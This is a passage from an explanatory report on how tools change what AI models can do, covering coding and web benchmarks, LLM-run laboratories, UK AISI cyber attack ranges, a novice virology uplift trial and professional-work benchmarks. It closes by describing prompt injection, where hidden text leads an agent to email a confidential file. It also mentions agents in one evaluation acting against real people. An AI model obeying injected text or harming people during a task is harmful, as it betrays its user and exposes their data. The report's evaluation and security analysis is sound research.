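Part of the small models' gain came from formatting. The added tools print locations in the format the answer requires, so a model can copy them. In attempts with at least one valid location, the gain for most Qwen3 models fell to 2 or 3 points. But all nine models gained when Bellam counted only whether they had found the right files, which doesn't depend on this formatting. Qwen3-0.6B gained 15.2 points and Qwen3-32B gained 2.4. The study doesn't show whether models fix more problems when they find the code more often. Bellam tried to test this, but the model fixed only 2 of 100 problems even when it was given the right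 files.

### Tools that models write for each other

Some web agents can replace a series of clicks with one call to a ready-made tool, much as the agents in OSWorld-MCP could. People write some of these tools, while language models write others by solving practice tasks and saving the steps as programs. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, compared both kinds with five models on WebArena, a test with copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. GPT-5-mini had written the tools in a system called WALT, GPT-4o had written those in SkillWeaver, and people had written those in Hybrid-Agent. Each cell gives the success rate without tools, then with them:

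| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 31.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

The tools that people wrote raised every model's score by at least 12 points. They connect directly to the websites' programming interfaces, so a model can get data or make a change without finding the right button. The tools that models wrote mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. WALT's tools raised the scores of the three models that had scored below GPT-5-mini and slightly lowered GPT-5's.

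Lou and colleagues then had different models write SkillWeaver's tools for one of the sites. GPT-5-nano scored 9.9% without tools, 12.1% with tools written by GPT-4o, 16.5% with GPT-5-mini's and 17.6% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 43.4% without tools, lower with tools from either weaker model, and only 44.5% with its own. The researchers describe this as passing ability from a strong model to a weak one. A strong model gains little from saved steps it could have worked out itself, and it may get stuck if the steps don't quite fit the page. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were so specific that no model called them.

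Every model in the table scored higher in WALT's harness without tools than in Hybrid-Agent with tools (52.9% versus 49.9% for GPT-5). WALT shows the model a screenshot of each page, while Hybrid-Agent gives it only text descriptions, which may explain some of the difference. Hybrid-Agent's large gains from tools are real, but they partly make up for a weak starting point, so someone choosing between the two systems by tool gain alone would pick the one with lower scores.

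### Pricing a tool in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because 5 points may be trivial on one and a breakthrough on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the tool:

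**CEG = C′ / C, where score(C′, no tool) = score(C, with tool)**

One way to measure how much tools add to a model's score is to estimate how much more computing power it would take to train a model that matches the score without them. "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" makes this estimate from published results for tools, prompting methods and other improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

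Bellam's results allow a rough estimate of how much larger a model with the basic set of tools must be to match one with the full set. Qwen3-4B scored 21.4% with the full set. With the basic set, the 8B model scored 15.7% and the 14B model 28.2%, so a model that matched the 4B's score would probably be between those two sizes. Based on the models' exact sizes, it would be 2 to 3.7 times larger than the 4B model. Qwen3-1.7B with the full set slightly beat the 8B model with the basic set, so for the 1.7B model the full set was worth about a fourfold increase in size. If all these models were trained on the same amount of text, training compute would rise by the same factors. That is a good gain for a search tool, but well short of the eightfold difference in size between the 4B and 32B models.

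Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends heavily on the task, and it can be calculated only if larger models do better than smaller ones without the tool. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 did no better than the much smaller Toolformer with its tool calls switched off, so nobody can calculate from those two scores how big a model without tools would have to be to match Toolformer with them.

### When tools expand what a model can solve

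Some tasks require tools, however much compute goes into training the model. Without access to a user's calendar, even a larger model can't know what is scheduled for next Thursday or move a meeting. For these tasks, the tool clearly expands what the model can do, and researchers don't need a placebo comparison to show it.

A tool's contribution is harder to judge when the model might have succeeded without it. A tool expands what a model can solve if the result contains something the model lacked and the model can use it. Python met both conditions for Codex on problems with large numbers. Bellam's smallest models often failed the second, since they could receive the right location and still not submit it.

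A tool that helps one model solve more problems may only confirm what a better model would have found without it. Searching by meaning led Qwen3-4B to code it would otherwise have missed, but Qwen3-32B had usually found that code already. A measured tool gain can therefore go out of date when a company switches to a new model, and the company may be paying for calls that no longer change the answer. It can find out by running a sample of its own tasks with and without the tool and counting how many answers the tool corrected and how many it made wrong.

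## Tools in laboratories and on computer networks

A language model without tools cannot run a chemistry experiment or break into a computer network. By 2023, language models could explain much of chemistry and computer security because textbooks and websites cover both at length. Researchers then connected models to laboratory robots and simulated networks to test how well the models could apply that knowledge.

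### How a model runs an experiment

A self-driving laboratory combines automated instruments with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. When a language model does the choosing, the work follows the usual tool loop, but the tools are slower and more expensive:

1. The model reads the goal, any earlier results and the documentation for the equipment.
2. It picks an experiment and writes instructions, such as how much of each liquid to mix and how long to heat it.
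3. The harness checks the instructions. In the automated biology laboratory of *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark for models in physical settings, the harness checks the volumes, the risk of contamination and the order in which devices run.
4. The equipment carries out the instructions, and instruments measure the result.
5. The model interprets the measurements and decides whether to stop, repeat the experiment or change it.

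A failed step needs more care in a laboratory than in software. If a robot stops halfway through dispensing a liquid, repeating the command could overfill the container, so *Words to World* requires the model to look again before it retries. A wrong command can also damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

Step 5 makes the laboratory a closed loop. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, puts systems that replay a fixed protocol at its lowest level of autonomy. To reach the survey's level for physical autonomy, a system must use experimental feedback to change what it does or concludes.

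### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave GPT-4 four commands: search the web, run Python code, search equipment documentation, and run an experiment. They called the system Coscientist. In its most demanding test, it had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules, using a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between plates. The researchers had already put the necessary chemicals on one plate, along with several alternatives.

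Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the chemicals, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed because it used the wrong name for a heater command. The heater had been released after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. Coscientist then searched the documentation and corrected the program, and it ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

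Coscientist needed more help with a simpler puzzle, finding which of three colours was in which well of a plate. It measured how the samples absorbed light and wrote code to analyse the data, but succeeded only after being prompted to think about how different colours absorb light. Code that runs without errors also doesn't guarantee a sound experiment. In another test, a remote laboratory ran Coscientist's code correctly but injected an air bubble along with the sample.

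Boiko and colleagues also compared models with and without web search on written instructions for making seven common compounds. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and counted anything below 3 as a failure. Every model without search failed on ibuprofen, while GPT-4 with search scored 3. GPT-4 with search scored 5 in every trial for four other compounds, including aspirin, but did worse than some models without search on the remaining two. The researchers suspect this is because those two compounds are so widespread. That explanation fits the later evidence that searching can make a model's answers worse when it already knows the answer.

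To test whether GPT-4 could learn from results, they had it choose reaction conditions and told it the yield after each choice. It had 20 tries, enough to cover 5% to 7% of the possible combinations. The score for each try was

**normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (best yield − average yield)**

If the average yield is 40%, the best is 90% and the model's choice gives 70% (invented figures), the score is (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.6. Random choices would average 0. GPT-4's scores rose over successive choices, and it beat Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. But the yields came from published tables, not from robot experiments, and the researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the tables in training. They also cautioned that the statistical method may have spent more of its tries exploring.

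*ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system. It used the ReAct loop with 18 tools, including literature search, programs that look up the properties of molecules and reactions, and a connection to a robotic synthesis platform. The researchers tried it on 14 tasks, which is enough to show that the approach works but too few to give a reliable success rate.

### Automated laboratories since 2025

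Before they had language models, laboratories could already automate the cycle of running experiments and using the results to choose the next ones. A-Lab, for example, used robots, databases and machine learning to make inorganic materials, and researchers had long used statistical methods to choose experiments. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, laboratories increasingly use language models as an interface to their software, documentation and protocols, so they need less special-purpose software.

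Robin, a 2025 system, used several agents to search the literature and analyse data. According to *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026), it identified two candidate treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and laboratory tests confirmed that they had an effect. The tests took place outside the body, so they don't show that either drug helps patients.

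OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The system proposed experiments, received the results and tried again. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reports that this cut the cost of producing a protein without living cells by 40%. The saving alone doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed, because a statistical method using the same robots might also have found a cheaper recipe.

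The most autonomous recent system is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026. A person types a prompt, and a team of agents designs and runs the experiment on more than 20 types of equipment. People restock the chemicals and service the machines. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), AutoDNA matched experts' yields in one method of making DNA and ran simultaneous protocols 3.2 times faster. It also stored digital content in DNA and recovered it exactly. Matching experts from a single prompt is impressive, though all of AutoDNA's published tests involved DNA.

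In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) tested a system in which people kept a larger role. Chemists set limits for the agent, which chose measurements, interpreted the data, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants (chemicals that remove electrons from others). An ordinary data-analysis script produced the same ranking, so that part didn't need a language model. Spotting failed experiments probably requires more judgement, and chemists agreed with the agent's decisions there.

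A laboratory also gives the agent a check on its claims, because the yield an instrument measures doesn't depend on how confident the model is. But the check covers only what the instrument measures. Suppose a model adds a new ingredient, the yield rises, and the model reports that the ingredient protects the catalyst. The measurement supports the claim about yield but not the explanation, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that nothing in the physical loop would catch a wrong explanation.

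*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey from September 2026, concludes that such systems can automate parts of the experimental cycle with a limited set of equipment but can't work unattended as general scientists. AutoDNA, which appeared two months later, automates more of the cycle, but the survey's conclusion still holds.

### What an attack range measures

Security researchers first tested language models with questions and then with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted a harder test because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and didn't represent the monitoring that a real defender might use.

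An attack range is a simulated network of computers and services. The model starts with some access and has to complete a series of steps to reach a goal, such as control of the whole network. Each step depends on earlier ones, so the test measures planning and persistence as well as knowledge of security. Researchers record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the goal.

A low score can be hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a stuck model may lack the security skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

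### The 32-step range

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. (An earlier paper gives 14 hours.)

That earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test.

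With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to finish a second range, based on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

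Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between the two Mythos versions precisely. If both were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The rise from 1.7 steps to complete solutions is far too large to attribute to chance.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-protected network because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

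### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This range has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. It took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

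In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models devised experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own software, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

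Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that an important security feature was off for technical reasons, and that no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A real company's security team might have noticed a 15-hour intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

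AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since bigger budgets, a better harness or human guidance could improve it. The models ran without internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had paused its riskiest tests earlier in the year after agents in one evaluation acted against real people.

The jump from no successes to success in every completed run probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Every run used the same network, so a model that can get past the network's hardest obstacle may do so each time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller but still large improvement on a separate set of tests that also require complete attacks, where the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

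### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied how much language models help people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet (76 people) or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters off (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology procedure. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction.

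The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but that isn't good evidence that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

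The trial was imprecise because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

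The models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Some help may also be hard to give in words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a photo of their work to one.

### Why the results differ

The trial differs from the other tests in at least three ways that could explain its weaker result:

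| | Novice trial | Automated laboratories | Attack ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A novice, with advice | Robots, on a model's instructions | The model, through software |
| Typical feedback | Hours to weeks | Seconds for code errors, longer for experiments | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Models | Mid-2025 | 2023 to 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Main comparison | People without models | Experts, scripts or none | Other models |

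The first possibility is that the person was the limiting factor. A novice has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the advice skilfully, while an agent skips these steps. Coscientist offers some support for this, because it completed its reactions with GPT-4, an older and weaker model than the ones in the trial. But its task was also much easier, since the researchers had laid out the chemicals in advance, whereas the novices had to pick theirs from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

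Slow feedback could also explain the result. When Coscientist used the wrong command name, it got an error message and could correct the program at once. A novice whose cells die may have lost several days, and has time for only a few such mistakes in eight weeks. An agent on a network can make many more attempts in the same time. Automated laboratories don't remove this difference, since a robot can't make cells grow faster.

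A model's age clearly matters in network attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra faced the same range, and only the newer model, Astra, solved it. Newer models might also give novices better advice on laboratory work, but success at attacking networks is weak evidence that they would.

These studies can't separate the three explanations because they differ in the actor, the speed of feedback, the model and the task all at once. Hong and colleagues measured how much a model adds to what a person can do, while AISI measured what a model can do by itself and didn't test how much it would help a human attacker. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

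A better experiment would use one laboratory task and two models, one from 2025 and one from 2026. Each model would advise a group of novices and also control a robot, and another group of novices would work without a model. The researchers could then separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of replacing novices with a robot. This would need a bigger trial or an easier task. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one, the researchers would need roughly 430 novices in each group.

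## Finished work: what tool-using systems deliver outside tests

Most paid work has no check like the instrument that shows whether a chemical reaction worked, or the attack range that records whether a model took control of the network. A floor plan or market report is finished when a client or manager accepts it, and it has value only if somebody uses it. Three benchmarks try to measure this kind of success with tasks from real occupations, and their highest published scores range from 15.8% to 74%. Studies of companies that already use these tools suggest that much of the gain from doing tasks with them is lost before the work is delivered.

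### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work. The test covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list.

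For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original tests with 47.6%. OpenAI built the test, so a rival's model coming first is slight evidence that it doesn't favor OpenAI's own models. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by Epoch AI.

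That doesn't mean GPT-5.2 Pro can do 74% of these people's jobs. Each task comes with all the information it requires, and the model makes one attempt without asking questions. The verdicts also partly reflect taste, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test, which ranks models against one another, and Astra came out about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Elo scale, a model that trails by d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

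**1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))**

which is about 44% here. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may simply be stopping too soon.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects, mainly from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Clients had already paid for most of the work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633; the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. One project was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover.

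Three people judge each submission, and the majority decides. The AI's work passes if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in the first tests, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on the cheaper ones. Across all the agents, the judges marked 45.6% of submissions as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

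In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported Remote Labor Index (RLI) scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard also ranks Fable 5 first.

Part of that rise comes from a better harness. The first agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software in an earlier test and still scored only 3.75%, so those two changes weren't enough by themselves. But the Center for AI Safety published no new results for older models in the July harness, so nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from the models.

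Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other two. If it had spent the full amount on every project, its 15.8% acceptance rate would put the cost of each accepted project at $150 / 0.158 = $949, including failed attempts. That is more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was presumably lower, and a client could reduce the cost further by giving the agent only the kinds of work it does well.

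Those jobs are hard to pick out, because long RLI projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. On OSWorld 2.0, however, every model failed the longest workflows. RLI covers more varied work, and agents need only minutes for digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't playtest a real-time game.

### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, argue that AI's successes on tests haven't changed most professions largely because the tests measure the wrong things. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so a benchmark of real professional work should lead to models that can do it. Their benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 13 groups of industries. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks.

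The agent works on a virtual machine with the software a professional would use. In one task, it has to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which means tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. A program then scores the result from 0 to 1 against an expert's version or a rubric. Automatic scoring takes little human effort, but it rules out work with no checkable answer. Sun and colleagues would accept rebuilding an existing game as a task, but not "design an RPG game with monsters".

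When the test appeared in June 2026, the best system, Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest. The average for all systems in the hardest tier was below 1%. Three months later, OpenAI reported scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5.

The September figures probably don't measure the same thing as the June ones. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* put Fable 5 at 22.0% in June, less than half its score in OpenAI's table. OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave partial credit, which more than doubled some models' scores on OSWorld 2.0. Astra's 59.3% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of professional tasks it can finish.

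### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts, based on their own work | Completed freelance projects | Experts' projects, rebuilt on a virtual machine |
| Judge | An expert in the occupation | Three trained people | A program |
| Success | As good as a professional's work | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | Matches a reference or rubric |
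| Latest top score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The top scores belong to different models, but that explains little of the difference between them. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and 2.5% on RLI at medium effort, and more effort would not have closed a gap that large.

Most of the difference comes from the kinds of work being tested. GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing, and the usual outputs are documents and spreadsheets. RLI's tasks mainly call for things to look at or listen to, such as 3D models, videos and music, which AI models are worse at making and checking. An AI model can also match a professional's memo more easily than it can produce every file in a design project, all consistent and in the right format.

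Results also depend on where the tasks come from. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, observes that tasks designed by experts state their requirements most precisely, while those rebuilt from a professional's workspace come closest to real delegation. A precise specification leaves the model less to work out for itself. APEX-Agents, a test based on banking, consulting and law, mixes the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, but the top score in February was 30%. The low score is partly due to the unrelated files and partly to the test's makers revising the tasks to be hard for models.

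None of the judges is perfect. RLI's evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes per submission and may have missed some faults. A grading program's reliability depends on what it checks. Dong and colleagues audited recorded failures and found no wrong verdicts among 24 from a test that checks business records, but 5 among 23 from a web test that often compares the wording of answers.

### More code, but not many more releases

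Developers have used these tools longer and more heavily than most workers, so their output is a good place to look for effects outside tests. A study by He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers at one firm, where the number of pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review before it is added to the program. The increase is large, but the count can also rise when developers split their work into smaller pieces, and one firm may not be typical.

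Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A simple formula shows how 180% can turn into 30%. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and tools make it k times faster while everything else stays the same, then

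**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

An increase of 180% means k = 2.8. With s = 36%, the speed-up is 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30, or 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the same team would produce only 56% more releases, because the other 64% of the work would remain. This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the study. It treats more activity as more speed and uses the highest estimate, 180%, and some of the additional code may never have been meant for release.

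### Firms and freelancers

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, little changed from the year before. These figures are executives' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. The profit figure also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a company whose gain grows from 1% to 5% counts the same in both years. Downloads of tools that let agents act rose steeply over roughly the same period, but downloads don't measure the work done with those tools.

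Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 American companies, from dental practices to investment funds. Only two companies had eliminated a job entirely and dismissed someone because of automation, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors. One financial company dropped well over a hundred overseas developers and data processors.

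All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers and the sample wasn't random, so the proportions don't apply to business in general. The cuts to contractors are still informative, because companies had already described this work precisely enough to send it to a stranger abroad and could give it to an AI system in much the same form.

Freelance marketplaces show what clients still pay people to do. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports on nearly 125,000 contracts settled through Useme, a Polish platform, in the year to September 2026. Copywriting contracts fell by 12% and translation contracts by 14%, and the platform's head says clients now give simple jobs like these to AI. The median value of a copywriting contract rose by more than 22%, which is consistent with the cheapest jobs disappearing. Video contracts rose by over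 two-thirds. Clients therefore seem to be replacing freelancers with AI for text, where models score well, and hiring more of them for video, where RLI found models weak. The figures don't establish the cause, though, and AI has also made video editing faster.

AI also creates some freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for similar work posted in the same month, while hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Clients were evidently buying more work rather than paying much more per hour. These associations don't show that AI caused the larger budgets.

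### Where the gains get stuck

Somebody has to review the work. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed a routine in which an expert lets the model try, checks the result, and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, and ignoring the model's running time, the expected time is

**R + (1 − w)H**

where R is the time to review, w is the chance that the work is acceptable, and H is the time the expert would need alone. The routine saves time only if R is less than wH. For a seven-hour task and a 74% chance of success, the expert can spend up to 5.2 hours reviewing and still come out ahead. For an 11.5-hour project and a 15.8% chance, the limit is 1.8 hours.

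This assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work. RLI's judges can compare each project with the freelancer's version, which a real client doesn't have. Models can't yet do the review reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice this. The Bun port avoided much of the problem because the old program's tests could check the new code.

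Work that passes review in isolation still has to fit with everything around it. A new feature may conflict with a colleague's, or need new documentation and staff who can answer questions about it. Companies also have trouble integrating the AI systems themselves. Some that Anthropic interviewed had bought AI software that newer models made obsolete within months.

Missing context causes failures that are harder to notice. The model may not know that a customer dislikes phone calls or that the company dropped a product last week, because nobody wrote it down. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when given less background. Connectors can supply only recorded information, and writing out the rest for the model takes up some of the time it was supposed to save.

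People also remain responsible for the result. An accountant who signs accounts has to answer for them, whoever or whatever prepared them, and can't safely sign more than they can check. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to carry on with sensible assumptions when a user doesn't reply, but to wait for an answer on consequential decisions. Waiting is prudent, but it stops the work until the person replies.

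Demand limits output even when all of this goes smoothly. A company may be able to release software 30% more often when its customers don't want 30% more of it. It may instead use the gain to cut costs or hire fewer people, as many of Anthropic's interviewees did, and a count of releases would miss both.

### Slow adoption or a lasting limit

The gap may be only a delay. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. On this view, capability tests give earlier warning of economic change than adoption rates and growth figures do.

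Anthropic's interviews offer some support. The companies that did best had reorganised work around AI, for example by having programmers also design the product and talk to customers. Automation ordered by senior management often stalled, partly because it needed help from the experts it might replace. Some gains also never showed up in the companies' accounts; one manager, for example, complained that employees who saved ten hours a week were using the time to walk their dogs.

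McKinsey's figures fit this reading only in part. The rise from 27% to 40% suggests that about a third of the large companies now scaling agents started within the past year, and they may need longer to profit. But most of the others were already scaling them a year ago, and the share of companies reporting any effect hasn't grown.

Brand and Burnham expect something in between: even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change individual jobs a great deal without eliminating them. They think people would still plan, delegate and check work, because the benchmark tasks are so self-contained.

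Another year of totals won't settle the question, because the models will also improve, and that alone could increase releases. A better test would compare companies that use the same models at the same date but first adopted AI models one, two or three years earlier. If companies need time to adjust, the earliest adopters should turn more of their coding activity into releases and profit. If they do no better than the newcomers, the limit is probably in the work or the market.

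To separate the causes further, a large company could give every team the same agents and randomly choose half the teams to reorganise how they review and release work. If those teams did clearly better, it would mean that procedures were holding the others back. If both groups released more but sold no more, demand would be the likelier limit. The company would need to record how long each change waits for review, how often reviewers reject it, how much time people spend correcting it, and whether customers use the result.

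## Instructions hidden in what the model reads

In prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, email or document, and a model that reads it follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to break into any computer, because the model already has access that its user gave it for other reasons. An injected instruction can lead an agent to email a confidential file to a stranger, for example. The agent may still deliver good work, so a reviewer who checks only the finished work won't notice.

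### Commands and data in one stream

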